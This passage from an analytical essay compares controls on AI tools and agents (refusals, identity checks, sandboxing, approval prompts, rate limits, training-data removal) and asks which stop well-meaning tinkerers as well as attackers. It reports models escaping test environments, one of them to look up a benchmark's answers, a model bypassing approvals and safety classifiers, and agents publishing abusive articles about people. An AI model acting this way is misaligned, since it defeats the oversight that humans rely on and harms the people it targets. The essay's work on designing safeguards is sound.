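Courts could also treat the accident and the response to it separately. A tinkerer who comes forward immediately and helps stop the damage would get a much lighter penalty than one who hides. Morris would then have had a reason to pick up the telephone that night, but only if he had already known about the rule.

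## Controls built into AI tools: which stop the curious and which miss them

A control built into a tool can affect everyone who uses it, as DJI's geofencing did, whereas a rule influences only people who have heard of it. AI developers have put a lot of work into controls that screen for malicious requests and users, but most tinkerers get past these without trying. Other controls limit what an AI agent can do, whoever is using it.

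### Refusals and account bans

Some refusals depend on the purpose a user states. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals fewer refusals, still forbids "any request with stated malicious intent". This rule stops someone who announces a plan to crash a school's network, but it does little to stop an attacker who doesn't state their intent, and nothing to stop a hobbyist who truthfully says they want to learn.

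Other refusals depend on the topic, so they affect curious and malicious people alike. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Fable 5.1 for the public and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the public version can find flaws in software but can't have it write code that exploits them. Safeguards pass requests for such code, and research questions in the life sciences, to the company's less capable Opus models.

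Topic-based safeguards also catch many harmless requests. Suppose a million tinkerers and 100 attackers ask about computer security, and a filter stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly stops 1% of the tinkerers. It stops 90 attackers and 10,000 tinkerers, so more than 99% of the people it stops meant no harm. Anthropic reports that its newer cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often in an average coding session. If wrongful stops in this example fell by the same proportion, the filter would still stop 4,000 tinkerers.

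Some curious users will treat a refusal as a challenge, as the jailbreaker Pliny does. Passing the request to a weaker model may provoke people less than refusing it, because they still get some kind of answer. This is a guess, since Anthropic's figures count interventions rather than what users did next.

Developers also watch for activity that resembles known criminal or state-backed groups and ban the accounts involved. Most tinkerers don't resemble any known group, and a ban comes only after the developer has noticed something. A ban can still stop an accident in progress, because closing the owner's account also cuts off the agent's access to its model. Bans are a real nuisance for attackers, but Puri (2026) points out in *Small models, big threats* that they also make models attackers can run offline more attractive.

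### Trusted access to cybersecurity tools

Developers now offer looser safeguards to people who verify their identity. Anthropic revised its program in October 2026, and OpenAI runs a similar one called Daybreak. Individuals can join only the lowest level of each program.

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Paid plan | Paid plan, with a physical security key |
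| Age limit | None listed among the requirements | 18 or over |
| Proof of identity | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Government ID and other identity checks |
| What an individual gains | Fewer blocks on defensive work, including on Mythos models | Fewer refusals on some models, but not the newest |
| Closed to individuals | Two higher levels for offensive testing | Daybreak Red |

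A tinkerer with an honest purpose and a clean record can pass either check. Anthropic says independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply, and it aims to answer within two days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists security education among the uses OpenAI approved, so a learner doesn't have to pretend to be a professional.

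AI companies do have rules that cover curious trespassers. OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorized break-ins whether or not they are malicious, and users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But checking a user's passport doesn't show whether they will follow that rule, or whether they will leave an agent running overnight.

Identity checks probably deter attackers more than curious tinkerers, because a criminal doesn't want to leave a name and a photograph. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the physical key also makes a vetted account harder to steal. OpenAI writes in *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

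These programs shut out some of the people most likely to experiment. OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, which would exclude the three British pupils who broke into their school's records and the boy in the Bandai case, though they could still use ChatGPT with its ordinary safeguards. Adults can also lose access, as when OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process and asked them to apply again.

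The higher access levels require more precautions as well as more proof of identity. Organizations that want Anthropic's Red Team Access must confirm that they control outgoing network connections, which is a form of containment. Individuals don't have to confirm this, but their access is also narrower. A hobbyist therefore has to prove their identity, but not that their experiments can't reach other people's systems.

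### Amateur biologists without an institution

The biology programs are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organizations, and the research must fit their "institutional mission". GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized biology model, became available worldwide in September 2026, but only to eligible organizations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). American university laboratories have their own application route, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription doesn't give access.

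Anthropic has begun enrolling life scientists to use its Mythos models, in partnership with the US government. Its discounted plan for scientists, described in *Expanding support for scientists*, requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Even scientists on this plan can't use Fable models for professional biology.

Someone working alone in a garage can't meet these conditions. A community laboratory might, since it is an organization and OpenAI allows "institutionally supervised scientific education". But OpenAI's terms also mention channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews and a named person responsible for insider threats, and a lab run by volunteers may have none of these.

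This exclusion matters less to most amateurs than to the few who attempt advanced work. Most of the amateurs surveyed in 2013 were doing basic experiments, and Anthropic says its biology safeguards now interrupt elementary and medical questions 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched. The amateurs who attempt advanced work are also the ones who could do the most damage by mistake.

Still, belonging to an institution is a poor measure of how careful someone is. The *Salmonella* outbreaks were linked to clinical and teaching laboratories, many of which could have filled in OpenAI's form.

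CSIS suggests the more precise approach of protecting whichever barrier AI is weakening. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the work. If planning is becoming easier but laboratory work is still hard, it makes sense to guard the materials. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can screen both the customer and the sequence, which would catch a dangerous order whether the buyer was malicious or had misunderstood what they were ordering. According to CSIS, the US framework for this screening was due for an update in August 2025, but the new version was still unfinished a year later.

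### Limits on what an agent can do

For an agent running at home, the barrier that has weakened is attention, since nobody has to be present while it works.

Rescorla's account of how agents work shows where a limit could go. The AI model acts only through an ordinary program called a wrapper, which sends it the user's request and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the web or running a command. The model returns the name of a tool, and the wrapper runs that tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished, and the user may not be told about any of the steps. Some tools can run any command the user could run.

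Because the wrapper carries out every action the agent takes, it can also block actions. It can keep the agent in an isolated environment, with no access to the owner's other files or to most of the internet. This protects outsiders from a careless owner, but an attacker who runs the wrapper on their own computer can turn isolation off. Isolation therefore mainly limits harm from people who never change the settings, so it matters whether it is on by default.

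AI tools differ in which protections are on by default. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in 2025, the agent ran in an isolated environment with internet access switched off. Anthropic's Claude Code asked permission by default before editing a file or running most commands. In early 2026, isolation was optional in OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, so the person installing it had to know to turn isolation on. In OpenAI's Daybreak, even approved users must switch on the reduced refusals.

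Isolation can also fail if it has a gap. OpenAI's test environment let models download approved software through one server, and in June 2026 the models took control of that server, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. A hobbyist's agent is much less likely to do this if its ordinary safeguards are on.

Limits on rate, running time and spending restrict the damage a mistake can do. An agent that sends one message a minute sends 1,440 a day, and a limit of 20 a day would prevent almost 99% of them. But the limit has to apply to whatever causes the harm. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), an article of 1,100 words, or roughly 1,500 tokens, costs about 7.5 cents to write. A $10 limit would protect the owner from a large bill but still allow more than 100 such articles about a stranger.

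Developers can also train a model to respect limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI offers it only to approved organizations, so it isn't available to hobbyists, who are less likely to have anyone checking the agent's work. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Anthropic found that the underlying model was less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints. Training like this helps when an owner forgets to set a limit in the wrapper, but it is less dependable than a wrapper that can't perform the action.

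### Users who approve everything

A wrapper can also pause before an action that is hard to undo, such as publishing a page, sending an email or deleting a file, and ask the owner to approve it. In principle this works well for tinkerers, because they don't want to cause harm and may stop once they see what the agent is about to do. It won't stop an attacker, who will approve the action.

Tinkerers may say yes to permission requests too. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. Most of those actions were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests. But someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

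Older research on web browsers suggests that people's attention to a warning depends on its design. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. The browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design may not explain the whole gap. In both browsers, people heeded more than three quarters of warnings about malicious software or fraudulent sites.

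Asking the owner to approve fewer actions should help. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests for approval in a day, one of them dangerous, and its owner reads only ten, chosen at random. The owner has a 5% chance of reading the dangerous one. If the wrapper allows harmless actions automatically and asks only about the ten that would be hard to undo, the owner can read them all. But the wrapper then has to sort actions correctly, and a program that checks only for file deletions may let a harmful blog post through.

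Automatic checks can replace some user approvals. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic acknowledges that the model behind Fable 5.1 can still sometimes bypass both approvals and these classifiers. An approval step is therefore a weaker barrier than removing the agent's access to whatever it might damage.

Some tinkerers will turn approvals off because they want an agent that works while they are away. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask him about replies, so he would probably have found approval requests annoying. A better default for people like him is to hold risky actions until somebody answers and let harmless work continue.

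### Identification, stopping and the receiving side

When an agent causes trouble, its victim needs to know that it is an agent and whom to contact. The agent's account could show both. Providing these details takes an honest owner little effort, and displaying them could prompt someone who had forgotten about an agent to stop it. An attacker would give false details or none, unless the platform checked them.

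Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from its newer models, which can show that Claude was probably involved but contains no information about the user. The company is offering the detection tool to certain organizations, including regulators, the media and independent researchers. Someone who found an abusive article about themselves might learn through one of these organizations that Claude had helped write it, but not who had been running the agent.

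Finding the owner does little good unless the owner can stop the agent quickly. A stop button that works from a phone would help a tinkerer who is out for the evening, much as the emergency stop helped the researchers at Xerox. But the button only helps if somebody notices the problem, and it has no effect on an attacker, who wants the agent to continue.

The people and companies affected can also set limits, and these work whether the person responsible is curious or hostile. If Bandai Channel had accepted no more than ten cancellations a minute, the boy's program would have cancelled about 2,300 accounts in the same time instead of 46,812. Human review can also work regardless of intent, as it did when a software maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent in the British AI Security Institute's tests.

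The drawback is that volunteers spend their time on someone else's experiment. Checking every contribution for signs of a runaway agent takes more work as the number of agents grows, even if none of them does any damage. Limits on new accounts reduce that work but also slow down human newcomers.

### Open-weight models

Refusals, bans and identity checks are weakest for open-weight models, which people can run and alter outside the developer's control. These models' safeguards may also be weak from the start. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work.

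Small models spread even more easily. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one modest benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. He also simulated campaigns such as voice-cloning fraud and disinformation, and estimated that an ordinary computer could run most of them. He cautions that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign to succeed. The campaigns needed less computing power than ordinary business and academic uses of AI, so limiting everyone's computing power would restrict legitimate users before it stopped the campaigns.

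A developer can still change what a model learns before releasing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the scores were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
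| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its gain over K3. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so it was a much better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model, though somewhat worse than it could have been.

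A small difference in skill may decide whether an attacker succeeds at a difficult break-in, but the attacker can also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. A tinkerer is more likely to keep the model they already have, and may benefit without noticing, because an agent less skilled at attacks is less able to break into something by accident. That protection is modest for a model that scored 81%, since K3 scored far lower and had already escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online.

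Unlike a refusal, removing material from a model's training data still works after someone downloads the model. It also gives a curious person less of a challenge, since there is no hidden answer to extract. But it works only for harms that need specialist knowledge, and an agent can embarrass or pester people without any.

### One unattended agent

In an invented case, a hobbyist sets up an agent at 5 p.m. on Friday to answer questions on a gardening forum, then goes away for the weekend. At 11 p.m. a moderator deletes one of its answers. The agent opens a free blog and, at midnight, publishes an article insulting her. It publishes another every three hours until the owner returns at 9 a.m. on Sunday, for a total of 11. The table applies each control to this case separately.

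| Control | What it does here | Articles published |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal based on stated purpose | Nothing, because the owner's purpose was harmless | 11 |
| Ban based on threat intelligence | Nothing, because the owner resembles no known group | 11 |
| Identity check | Nothing, because the owner passes | 11 |
| Removing cyberattack material from training | Nothing, because insults need no hacking | 11 |
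| $10 spending limit | Probably nothing, because text is cheap | 11 |
| Limit of two articles a day | Stops the rest of each day's articles | 4 |
| Visible owner and an easy stop | The moderator writes at 8 a.m. on Saturday and the owner stops the agent at once | 3 |
| 12-hour limit on running time | Stops the agent at 5 a.m. on Saturday | 2 |
| Owner's approval before publishing | Holds the first article until the owner reads it | 0 |
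| Isolation that allows only the forum | Blocks the blog | 0 |
| Review of new accounts by the blog site | Holds the first article | 0 |

The zeros depend on favorable assumptions. The owner and the blog site's reviewer could both approve the article without reading it. An agent confined to the forum could insult the moderator there. The model might also have refused to write the article, whatever the owner's purpose, though MJ Rathbun's article shows that such refusals are not reliable.

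The effect of a time limit also depends on when the agent starts. A 12-hour limit prevents nine of the articles about the moderator but not the first, which may do most of the harm if other people copy it. If the agent had started at 11 a.m., the same limit would have stopped it just as she deleted the answer, before it wrote anything about her.

If the hobbyist had used an open-weight model on a home computer, every control that reduced the number of articles could still have worked, because none depends on the company that made the model. The owner, the owner's software or the blog site applies each one.
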